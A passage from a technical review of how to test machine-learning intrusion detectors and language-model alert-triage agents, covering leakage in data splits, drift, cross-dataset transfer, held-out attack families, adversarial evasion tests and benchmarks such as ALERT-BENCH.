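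Some of these changes can't explain the fall. Training on fewer normal flows usually makes a detector raise more alerts, which should increase recall, yet recall fell most. Tuning should also raise the scores, and because Campos reports every setting's score on the held-out runs, the best of the eight scores is probably a little too high. The depth limit is a more likely cause. The random forest's F1 rose from 0.289 at depth 3 to 0.519 at depth 10, the deepest Campos tried, and might have risen further with deeper trees.

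Results also depend on how a run is defined. Campos approximated some runs by day and merged similar attacks, for instance treating five denial-of-service tools as five runs of one attack. When the run left out is Hulk, one of those tools, the detector must recognise a tool it has never seen, which is harder than recognising a second Hulk attack. Hulk supplies more than 40% of the attack flows, so success or failure on that run can move recall by 40 points.

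The corrected data provide the strongest evidence that the split is not the only cause of the fall in F1. With runs held out there too, F1 was 0.949. Campos did not try a random split on this version, but F1 cannot exceed 1, so the split can account for a drop of at most about 0.05 there. Most of the fall on the original data therefore depends on the data errors as well as the split. Plausibly, the leftover flows and failed attacks described by Engelen and colleagues are alike within a run, so a detector can learn them under a random split but not when the run is held out. This remains an inference because the two versions also differ in which attacks they count. Settling it would require running identical models with both splits on both versions.

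### Testing on later traffic

Networks change as people install new software, and attackers change their tools, so the data a detector sees changes over time. Researchers call this drift. A random split hides drift because the detector trains on samples from the whole period, including some newer than those it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019), a study of malware classifiers, raised this problem. It is the usual reference in security for time-ordered testing, in which all the training data is older than any of the test data.

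*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint from June, applied the idea to 876,000 flows from CIC-IDS2018. It kept the models, features and data fixed and changed only the split. The models had to name one of 15 classes, and the score is the plain average of the F1 for each class:

| Split | Random forest | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 60/40 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
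| Earliest 60% of each class against the latest 40% | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.796 |
| Earliest 60% of all flows against the rest | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

The laboratory staged different attacks on different days, so the last split left seven attack types out of training, and the random forest identified none of their flows. Its false-positive rate was only 0.1%. The scores hardly fell when every type was present in training, so the preprint concludes that new attack types caused the collapse and that gradual drift was mild.

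The second half of that conclusion goes too far. An attack type in this dataset often ran only once. Campos counts a single botnet run, for example, so the earliest 60% and the latest 40% of the botnet flows come from the same attack. The middle row therefore has the same leak as the random split and can only measure drift within a run. In the preprint's check for leaks, scrambling the labels reduced the score to chance. But scrambling gives near-identical flows unrelated labels, so this check can't detect runs that straddle the split. The experiment tested the classifier on the same run and on unknown attack types, but not on a new run of a known attack some months later, which is the result a SOC would most want.

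Splitting the data at a single date also gives only one test period, which may be unusual. Testers can instead repeat the split at later dates, for example by training on January to March and testing on April, then training on January to April and testing on May. They should first check that their software reads the dates correctly. The CIC-IDS2018 files put the day before the month, and according to the preprint, software that assumes the opposite order turns ten days of recording into two.

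### Moving a detector to another network

Campos also trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CIC-IDS2018, then did the reverse. The random forest had an F1 of 0.776 in the first direction and 0.459 in the second, while XGBoost had 0.381 and 0.274. The 0.776 is slightly higher than the best score with runs held out inside CIC-IDS2018, so the change of network did not visibly hurt that model. But the random forest flagged about 11% of normal flows. On the same data, XGBoost flagged only about 0.1% of them but caught less than a quarter of the attacks. Neither would suit a SOC at that threshold, even though this was an easy transfer between two testbeds that used largely the same attack tools.

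*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* describes a random forest trained on normal traffic and DDoS floods from CIC-IDS2018, then tested on two recording days from CIC-DDoS2019, which contains other kinds of flood. The Matthews correlation was −0.04 on one day and −0.08 on the other, slightly worse than guessing, because the model classified almost everything as normal. Of the 45 features the datasets share, 36 had shifted severely by a common rule of thumb.

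The preprint then adjusted the model's confidence scores using the earliest 1% to 10% of each day's flows, with labels. The model's confidence soon came close to its actual accuracy on both days, but its verdicts improved much less on one day, where the correlation peaked at 0.26, than on the other, where it reached 0.71. An operator who watched only the confidence scores would have thought the model had recovered on both days. Even on the better day, it flagged at least 18% of normal flows.

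Other studies have also found that a model's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was 95.1% accurate within UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% within ToN-IoT, but did far worse when trained on one and tested on the other. Mixing datasets can help, however. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti as showing that evaluation across datasets can also widen the range of attacks a detector covers, without extra labelling.

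The performance of published detectors varies just as much from one dataset to the next. In *Expectations Versus Reality*, Huynh, Hesford and colleagues (2025) tried to run many recent detectors, but missing code and data preparation problems ruled out most of them. They tested four on five datasets, and none performed best on all five. The most consistent, NEGSC, had an average F1 of 0.81. HELAD reached 0.99 on one dataset of botnet traffic, but a buyer could not have predicted from that score how it would do on the others.

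*Expectations Versus Reality* (Hesford, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, ranked a deep neural network first, with an average F1 of 0.85. On all five datasets, the network's recall was 1.000 and its accuracy equalled its precision. When precision is below 1, this is possible only if the detector flagged every flow as an attack. Its high F1 scores reflect test sets made up almost entirely of attacks. On UNSW-NB15, its figures imply that 98% of the test flows were attacks, while HELAD's imply about 2%. The two detectors either faced different test sets or used opposite labels. The 2025 version tested a different set of detectors, which did not include this network.

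### How common these faults are

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten faults. The last column counts only the papers in which a fault was fully present:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
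| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system, or discusses its limits, outside the laboratory | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | The score ignores rare attacks or the cost of false alarms | 33% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The paper compares the system with few or no other methods | 20% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts | 20% |
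| Inappropriate threat model | Nobody considers attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers choose settings or thresholds on the test data | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | Readers get a false idea of performance because attacks are rare | 10% |

Data snooping includes leaks such as randomly splitting related cases between the training and test sets, or training on data from after the test period. It was at least partly present in 73% of the papers, and every paper had at least three of the ten faults. The papers cover many security topics, so these shares are only a rough guide to intrusion detection.

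*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models in areas such as finding software flaws. It found data leakage fully or partly present in 20 papers and likely in another 27. "Likely" usually means that the test data were public before the model's makers finished collecting its training data, so the model may have been trained on them. This can rarely be proved because the makers don't disclose what data they used. In an experiment on detecting flaws in code, adding 20% of the test data to the training data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11.

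### Choosing a split for a claim

A tester should choose a split that matches the claim. A company that wants to catch further password-guessing runs on its own network should hold out whole runs from that network, preferably the latest ones. If it plans to retrain the detector every month, the tester should also retrain it monthly and test each version on the following month's data. A vendor that sells one trained model to many customers has to hold out all data from some customers. If the claim covers unknown kinds of attack, the tester needs to hold out entire attack families. A random split of flows supports none of these claims, though engineers can use it to check that their software works.

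Strict splits between training and test data leave few independent test cases. If an attack type has two runs and the detector catches each one after training on the other, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall is 16% to 100%. The tester should report how many runs of each attack type were in the test, as well as the number of flows.

If a dataset contains only one attack, no way of splitting it into training and test data can show whether the detector would catch another. Arp and colleagues examined such a dataset, a 119-minute recording of a small network in which the Mirai botnet starts to spread after 74 minutes. Normal traffic seems to stop at that moment. A rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window had about the same area under the ROC curve as Kitsune, a well-known detector built from autoencoders. Splitting the recording differently would not help, because it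 contains no second infection to test on.

The best remedy is to stage the attack again on another day, with different settings and from another machine. If that isn't possible, a second dataset may contain the same attack, and Campos kept some attack types with only one run so that they could be tested this way. A detector that succeeds on the second dataset has passed a harder test than a new run on the same network. If it fails, the tester can't tell whether the new run or the new network was responsible. Campos also merged some attacks with similar ones, but the claim is then about a whole category of attack instead of one tool.

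A tester can also train on the first part of the single run and test on the second, as long as only a failure counts as evidence. A detector that misses the rest of an attack it has already seen will probably miss the next one too, but catching the rest proves very little. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* advises against forcing a comparison when the data cannot support a valid split. In that case the tester should list the attack type as untested and leave it out of the overall recall.

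## Testing on new attacks and on attackers who adapt

A test on held-out runs measures whether a detector recognises new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on. Real attackers also use techniques missing from its training data, and some change their behaviour to evade the detector. Research papers often call all of this "zero-day detection", so readers have to check which attacks the testers used.

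### What "zero-day" can mean

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the maker of the software or hardware doesn't yet know about, so defenders have had zero days to fix it. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) examined records of 937 such flaws and found that the attackers mostly behaved in familiar ways, even though the flaws were new. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, existed for more than eight years before anyone disclosed it. Attackers then used it for an old purpose, running their own code on other people's servers.

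This finding partly follows from the sources, because the two largest catalogues list only software flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure. A new technique that needs no unknown flaw could not appear in them. The finding still changes what a test should look for. A detector may catch a zero-day attack by the familiar steps that follow the break-in, or miss it because the traffic looks ordinary. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Snort detected 17% of 183 attacks on flaws that its installed rules did not cover.

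Researchers who build learned detectors use the word more loosely, usually for one of three things, and each needs its own test:

| What is new | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A changed version of a known attack | A password-guessing tool that sends larger packets than the one in the training data | Vary the known attack within stated limits and measure recall again |
| An attack family absent from training | Port scans, for a detector that trained only on floods and password guessing | Train without the family, then test on it |
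| An attack designed against this detector | An intruder who learns what raises alerts and avoids it | Let people or search programs try to evade the detector, with stated knowledge and effort |

### Leaving out one family at a time

The usual test for an absent family is leave-one-family-out testing:

1. Sort the attack labels into families, keeping variants of one technique together.
2. Remove one family from the training data and from any data used for tuning.
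3. Train the detector from scratch on normal traffic and the remaining families.
4. Set the threshold on separate normal flows, so that the false-positive rate meets a stated limit.
5. Measure recall on the missing family, and measure false positives on normal flows that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Repeat with several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine which flows the training sample contains and how the model begins.
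7. Put the family back, remove the next one, and report every family and seed as well as the average.

Researchers break the rule against tuning on test data if they choose features or settings using results from all the attack families, because the family held out for testing has then already influenced the detector.

Zaro (2026) originally planned to use altered copies of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and to leave out whole attack families only to check the stand-ins. The two tests gave such different results that the mismatch became the subject of the paper, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*.

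Zaro used about 1.7 million corrected flows from CIC-IDS2017, with duplicates removed, and grouped the attacks into six families. Four detectors were trained: a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network (which looks for local patterns in the list of features) and a transformer (the design behind language models, applied to flow features). Zaro set each threshold to target a 1% false-positive rate and averaged every result over five random seeds.

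To alter the known attacks, Zaro changed only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker could influence, such as the size and timing of the packets the attacker sends. Some changes were random. For others, a search program looked for the change that most lowered the detector's score. The smaller limit allowed a typical feature to grow to about double its value, and the larger limit to about five times. Recall was as follows:

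| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unchanged | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known attacks, random changes, larger limit | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Known attacks, worst searched change, smaller limit | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Known attacks, worst searched change, larger limit | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
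| Families absent from training, average of six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Detectors need separate tests against random changes to attacks and against changes designed to evade them. Random changes up to the larger limit hardly affected the convolutional network, but it caught fewer than one in five attack flows when a search chose changes of the same size. The two tree-based detectors withstood both. Zaro also tested them with an exact search, which covers every permitted change. At the smaller limit, this search confirmed that at least 99.8% of the attack flows tested could not evade either model. Zaro suggests that the trees rely on features the attacker could not change, such as the victim's replies, but did not verify this.

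A detector's robustness to altered attacks was a poor guide to how well it caught new ones. The random forest and XGBoost both scored 99.7% on robustness, but the random forest caught almost twice as many flows from new attack families. An altered flow still resembles the original attack, while flows from a new family may have quite different sizes and timings. The gap between robustness and detection of new families ranged from 24 percentage points for the random forest to 72 for the transformer.

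### Results by family and by seed

The averages conceal large differences between families:

| Missing family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from one machine | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed flood | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
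| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

All four detectors caught the distributed flood, probably because the training data still included floods from a single machine. But after training on distributed floods, the two neural networks missed about 96% of single-machine floods. Excluding the distributed flood lowers the transformer's average from 22.8% across all six families to about 7% across the other five.

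Results varied nearly as much between seeds as between families. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. A SOC usually runs one trained model, so its chance of catching a new attack may depend on which flows were in the training sample. A vendor that trains the transformer only once could report either 88% or 0% detection of botnet flows.

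Most of this did not show in the area under the ROC curve. XGBoost scored 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only about 10% of them at the 1% threshold. It ranked most of the scans above most normal flows but below the 1% of normal flows it found most suspicious. A working network would usually need a stricter threshold, which could only lower recall further.

Anomaly detectors did worse in this test, although they ought to have an advantage because they need no examples of attacks. An isolation forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 10.5% of the flows from the six families on average, and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Zaro also tried classifiers that raise an alert whenever they have low confidence that a flow is normal. With this rule, XGBoost's average rose to 52.7%, but the random forest's fell to 67.0%.

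Zaro repeated the experiment on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three of the detectors and three seeds. Recall on attack families missing from training averaged 83.3% for the random forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the convolutional network. Every detector again did much better on altered attacks. The tree-based models mainly missed port scans and web attacks. XGBoost's recall on unseen password guessing was 100% on this dataset but 4% on the first, so the same detector and procedure can give opposite results for the same kind of attack on data from two laboratories.

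### How far these results reach

Two of the six families have only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, and Zaro draws no conclusions about either. The evidence for the others is also weaker than their flow counts suggest, because CIC-IDS2017 contains only 14 attack runs.

The paper's confidence intervals describe variation between seeds, so they don't show how a detector would do on a seventh family. As a rough estimate, treating the six families as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 100% for the random forest's average of 76.2%.

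The attack families are not a random sample, because the dataset's makers chose them, and a new attack may resemble none of them. Leave-one-family-out testing can therefore show that a detector fails on a family it did not train on, but a high score is evidence only that the detector can generalise among the chosen families.

The score also depends on how the tester groups attacks into families. If Zaro had put both kinds of flood into one family, the detectors could not have learned from one kind to detect the other. A tester can check for this effect by leaving related families out of training together. All the attacks also come from one laboratory, so a detector could catch a "new" family by relying on a trait that the laboratory's setup gave to every attack.

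That problem may affect the older results of Sarhan and colleagues, who left out each of the nine attack types in UNSW-NB15 in turn. They call the procedure zero-shot learning, a term for recognising classes that have no training examples. They tested it on two versions of the dataset, which describe the same recorded packets with different sets of features:

| Missing attack type | Neural network, original features | Random forest, original features | Neural network, NetFlow features | Random forest, NetFlow features |
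|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 20.1% | 14.8% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| Exploits | 90.3% | 94.4% | 81.5% | 59.3% |
| Average of all nine | 85.5% | 80.7% | 92.5% | 87.4% |

The averages are much higher than Zaro's, even though these detectors flagged well under 1% of normal flows. One possible reason is the time-to-live value, which Flood and colleagues found to be a strong shortcut in this dataset. Sarhan and colleagues list addresses, ports and timestamps among the fields they removed, but not time-to-live. The high recall on unseen attack types may be partly due to the attacks sharing machines.

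Fuzzers, which send malformed input to a program to find out what breaks it, were still hard to catch. With the original features, the random forest missed 85% of them, yet its overall accuracy was 96.9% because most flows in the test were normal. Switching to NetFlow features raised its recall by 36 points on fuzzers and lowered it by 35 on exploits. Anyone making a claim about detecting new attacks therefore has to name the features as well as the model.

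### Other tests of "new" attacks

NSL-KDD, which goes back to the DARPA recordings of the 1990s, has a test file with attack types that its training file lacks. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) drew 2,000 flows from this test file, including 826 attack flows of known types and 300 of new ones. A random forest trained on the whole labelled training file caught 76.4% of the known types and 26.3% of the new ones. An isolation forest caught 57.3% of the new ones. Both flagged about 2% of normal flows, so the comparison is fair. The isolation forest's advantage on new attacks reverses Zaro's result, in which the random forest did far better than the anomaly detectors.

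The new types in NSL-KDD still belong to the same four broad categories as the old ones, so this is an easier test than leaving out a family. Recall on new attacks also means little without the number of false alarms. Another random forest, trained on one labelled flow from each category, caught every new attack but also flagged about 764 of the 874 normal flows.

The same study tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. With one example per category, they caught 71.3% and 74.7% of the new attacks and flagged about 7% and 5% of normal flows. But these attack types have been public for decades, and the text such models are trained on may well describe them, so attacks missing from the prompt's examples were not necessarily new to the models.

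Some researchers give the detector a few labelled examples of the new attack, which is called few-shot learning. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann, 2026) reviews 21 such studies. Most used five examples or fewer per class, but five studies did not give the number. Six studies reported F1 on CIC-IDS2017, with scores from 0.673 to 0.995. These tests measure how quickly a detector can learn an attack after analysts have found and labelled it. That is useful to a SOC, but it does not show that the detector would catch the attack the first time.

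A split by time can also include new attacks in the order they appeared. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Bui, Boffa and colleagues that did this with BERT, a small language model, after further training on security data. The model's class-weighted accuracy fell from 98% on an ordinary split to 79% on later data with new attacks.

### Changing the numbers or changing the traffic

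An attacker who adapts to a detector has to change real traffic, but most researchers who simulate one change the numbers in the flow record. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. Write z for the original object, such as the traffic of an attack, and φ(z) for the features that the detector computes from it. The two kinds of test then look for different things:

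- Feature-space test: a change δ, within set limits, for which the detector classifies φ(z) + δ as normal.
- Problem-space test: a transformation T of the traffic itself, for which the detector classifies φ(T(z)) as normal and T(z) is still a working attack.

Testers cannot directly convert a successful feature-space result into traffic, because the feature mapping φ usually has no inverse. Many different recordings give the same features, and some combinations of features match no recording at all. For example, no flow can last twice as long with the same number of bytes and the same number of bytes per second. Changing real traffic also alters features the tester didn't mean to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

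They list four things that the designer of a problem-space test has to specify:

- which changes are available to the attacker;
- which functions of the original have to survive, and which tests will check this;
- what would make the result look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which simple filters or clean-up steps, apart from the model, the changed version has to get through.

Their own experiments used a collection of 170,000 Android apps. Producing a working malicious app that evaded a well-known detector took a few minutes on average. The experiments did not test network traffic, but they show that limits on how real objects can be changed don't always protect a detector.

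Zaro's study altered flows in feature space, and an audit found that between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke at least one of the arithmetic relations that hold in every real flow record. Zaro then repeated most of the experiment with the eight relations enforced. At the smaller limit, recall under the worst change the search found stayed at 99.8% for the tree-based models and was 94.3% and 93.2% for the neural networks, so the conclusion did not change. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that some sequence of packets could produce the flow. But the check takes little effort, and a feature-space test that omits it may be measuring the response to impossible traffic.

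### Stating what the attacker knows and can do

A recall figure under attack has no meaning until the tester describes the attacker. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, name five things that the description should cover. They assume an intruder who already controls at least one machine inside the network:

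| What to state | Possible answers | What they consider realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | None, read, or change | None |
| Knowledge of the features | None, some, or all | Some, from general expertise |
| Knowledge of the trained model | None, some, or all | None |
| Feedback from the detector | None, a few attempts, or unlimited | None, or a few uncertain attempts |
| Where the attacker makes changes | In the traffic or in the features | In the traffic |

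Intruders get little feedback from a detector because its alerts go only to the security staff. Each trial also adds suspicious traffic that another defence may detect. But a determined attacker could buy a commercial product and study it privately. A vendor with thousands of customers should therefore test against an attacker with unlimited attempts, while an organisation that built its own detector can justify allowing fewer attempts.

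*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2024 review, notes that researchers often don't explain how the attacker would get what the attack requires, such as a substitute model to practise on.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and direct control over its input features. They admit that this is generous to the attacker, but argue that a detector that holds up under these conditions should also hold up under milder ones. In about 2,200 experiments, neural networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were harder to fool.

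The argument holds for a detector that passes if the search for evasions was thorough. Most searches miss some successful evasions, so measured recall under attack is an upper limit unless an exact search confirms it, as Zaro's did for the trees. A failure is harder to interpret, because a detector that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may still do well against one who has to guess. The tester should therefore also test it against a realistic attacker before rejecting it.

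*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025), a study of networks inside cars, covers several of these points in separate experiments. One varies how much the attacker knows. Another compares the signals of the original and altered attacks to check that the altered attacks would still have their effect on the vehicle. A third limits the attacker's computing power, because messages in a moving car leave no time for long calculations.

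The tester should keep the threshold fixed and report recall on both the unaltered and the altered attacks. An altered attack should count as an evasion only if it still works and raises no alert. elShehaby and Matrawy count every change from a correct label to a wrong one as an evasion. If a detector names the type of attack, that rule would also count a flood mislabelled as a port scan, even though the alert would still reach an analyst. The tester should also report effort, for example by showing how recall falls as the number of attempts grows from one to ten to a hundred. Otherwise, a detector evaded on the first attempt looks the same as one evaded on the thousandth.

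The choice of test can change which detector scores higher. Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on flow records written as text. The two scored about the same on data from the same network. On another network, XGBoost led by 15 points of F1, and RoBERTa flagged 78% of normal flows. The two networks had almost no attack types in common, so this comparison tested new attacks and a new network at once. Under medium-strength evasion, RoBERTa led by about 17 points. A buyer who saw only one of these three results could not have known that the others differed.

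### People as adaptive attackers

Search programs explore only the changes that a researcher has allowed. Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthCup*, instead invited 52 people in 12 teams, most of them from professional security companies, to attack a testbed that combined an office network with simulated industrial controls. Each team had its own copy with 13 machines, and every alert cost points:

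penalty = sum over all detectors and severity levels of (weight × number of alerts)

The team with the lowest penalty won, so teams had an incentive to stay hidden. They could start again with new passwords, but each reset after the first multiplied their penalty. They also had to explain in writing how they reached the goal, which gave the organisers a record to compare with the alerts.

Before the contest, the organisers tried out their planned attack routes and wrote rules for two open-source detectors, Wazuh and Suricata. With these rules, the detectors caught every route. But in the contest, the teams used 32 techniques, and 11 of them raised no alert from any of seven detector configurations, including two with the custom rules.

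The organisers wrote the rules with their own routes in mind, so the perfect score was close to guaranteed. They also chose the weaknesses that the teams could exploit, so the 32 techniques are not a random sample. The "false-positive rates" of 68% to 95% that Kern and colleagues report for Wazuh are the share of its alerts that were false, or 100% minus its precision. The testbed had little ordinary user activity, so these shares would be different on a working network.

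The teams could see alerts on a scoreboard almost as they happened, which most real intruders cannot do. In the terms of Apruzzese and colleagues, they had generous feedback, but they had only a day. To check realism, Kern and colleagues compared the contest with a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has attacked American infrastructure. All 28 of the listed techniques that could apply to the testbed occurred in the contest. This supports the choice of techniques, but it doesn't show that the teams hid them as well as the real group would.

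Learned anomaly detectors were largely absent from the contest. Two vendors declined because their products need about 500 machines to learn what is normal. The contest is therefore better evidence about how to test than about machine learning. A SOC could use the same format with its own detector, and should also measure the time from the first attack step to the first alert, which Kern and colleagues left for later. They had not put logging software on the teams' machines because they feared it would discourage people from taking part.

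### Intrusions run by AI agents

AI may increase every kind of novelty described above. Roszeitis and colleagues write that attackers increasingly use generative AI to alter the content of attacks and tailor them to particular systems. Jibunoh and colleagues point to Anthropic's Mythos model, which has found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. But the public datasets in these tests hold traffic recorded between 1998 and 2018, and the attackers in the contest were teams of people, so the scores don't directly measure how well a detector would recognise an intrusion run entirely by an AI agent. A tester could find out by entering AI agents in the same kind of contest, under the same penalties as the human teams, and comparing which techniques raise alerts.

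## Testing language models that triage alerts

A triage agent chooses its own searches, so it can reach a correct verdict through a poor investigation, and counting correct verdicts doesn't show this.

Suppose an agent receives a password-guessing alert for a server. It searches for other activity on that server but mistypes the server's name, finds no records and closes the alert as harmless. The verdict is correct if a backup script with an expired password caused the alert, but if an intruder caused it, the mistake lets the attack continue. Most alerts are harmless, so an agent that works this way can still get most of its verdicts right.

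### What to score besides the verdict

Testers need a log of every search the agent runs, with the query and its result. The log should distinguish a search that matched nothing from one that failed with an error. Testers can then check which evidence the agent fetched and whether its decision followed from that evidence. They can also run the agent again on the same alerts to measure how often its verdicts agree.

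To score the evidence, someone has to list the relevant facts beforehand. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services did this for 794 test cases, replaying 129 patterns from real incidents in controlled cloud accounts. They wanted to catch "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert without discovering anything. For each case, security engineers listed the findings that a thorough investigation should produce, and marked a finding as novel if it was not in the alert and the agent needed a tool to discover it. If an alert reports stolen credentials, for example, a novel finding might be which files the thief then opened.

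Their own agent, the only one they tested, caught 97.1% of the 475 attack cases but reported only 41.9% of the novel findings. Its verdicts on attacks were much better than its investigations. The 41.9% is probably too high for an overall rate, because it equals the highest rate among the four attack types. The other three lie between 18.0% and 35.7%, and the average weighted by number of cases is about 34%. The matching method is also crude, because a program credits a finding if the agent's report shares enough of its words in the same order. A report that says "the thief did not open the payroll file" could therefore earn credit for finding that the thief did open it.

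The security software company Elastic checks whether models back up their answers with tool calls. It plants one simulated intrusion in a live system, records every tool call, and has a judge grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. An answer that lacks the necessary tool calls can score at most 6 out of 10, so a model that declares a file malicious without looking it up can't score well, even if the file is malicious. This rule doesn't catch a model that runs a search and ignores the result. A tester can look for that by changing the evidence, for instance adding a successful login after a series of failed ones, and checking whether the verdict changes.

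Two agents with the same recall can differ widely in consistency. Suppose agent A catches the same 60 of 100 attacks on every run, while agent B has a 60% chance of catching each attack on each run. Two runs of A always agree, but two runs of B agree on only 52% of the attacks on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Repeating A would leave its recall at 60%. Running B three times and escalating every alert that at least one run escalates would raise recall to 94%, but would also produce more false alarms.

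A stable overall score doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable. Begimher and colleagues averaged ten runs and report standard deviations of one to three percentage points. Agent B's recall on 475 attacks would vary by only about two points between runs, even though its verdict on each attack is close to a coin toss. Testers should therefore report how often runs agree on each alert. Runs can disagree even when a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite repeated all 169 verdicts at that setting, but the newer Gemini 4 did not always repeat its verdicts.

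### Five agent designs on 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, to test agents that must find their own evidence. They replayed the logs of a laboratory network through Wazuh as the SIEM and gave the agent one alert at a time. The agent could fetch related alerts, search for a user or address, count alerts, look for unusual patterns and look up machines. They hid the correct label until scoring.

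They compared five common designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three tool calls and decides in one pass.
- ReAct chooses each search after reading the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and may change it.

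Each design investigated every alert once, so the study does not measure agreement between runs. Each of the five designs dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest, Direct-Prompt, had the best F1, 0.744. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and had the worst F1, 0.371.

Empty searches help explain the missed attacks. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The other designs showed the same pattern, and 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts across all five came from investigations that found no records. For harmless alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 points. The agents apparently took an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, even when it was an attack.

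The agents became less accurate when they reviewed their own work. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Both methods reviewed the verdict in the same context that had produced it, and when Self-Refine changed a verdict, it usually had not found any new record.

The five designs also missed different attacks. The best single design escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts, but 199 of them, or 88%, were escalated by at least one design. Combining all five would not have solved the problem, because together they also escalated 143 harmless alerts.

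Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. A strategist gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. An adversary sees the evidence but not the strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge makes the final decision or asks for another round. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same model and tools, AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958. It missed seven attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

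### Two rules that find almost every attack

The paper also lists how many attack and harmless alerts each detection rule produced. One rule fires when a web server returns a "bad request" error, and another when the same source causes such errors repeatedly. The first produced 187 attack alerts, the second produced 33, and neither produced any harmless alerts.

A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed the rest would have a recall of 220/225, or 97.8%, and perfect precision. Its F1 would be 440/445, or about 0.989. Tsegai and colleagues did not run this comparison, and the calculation is not theirs. In the table, it appears beside the six agents, with some of their counts worked out from the published rates:

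| System | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 116 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 69 | 0.371 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.958 |
| Escalate two rules | 5 | 0 | 0.989 |

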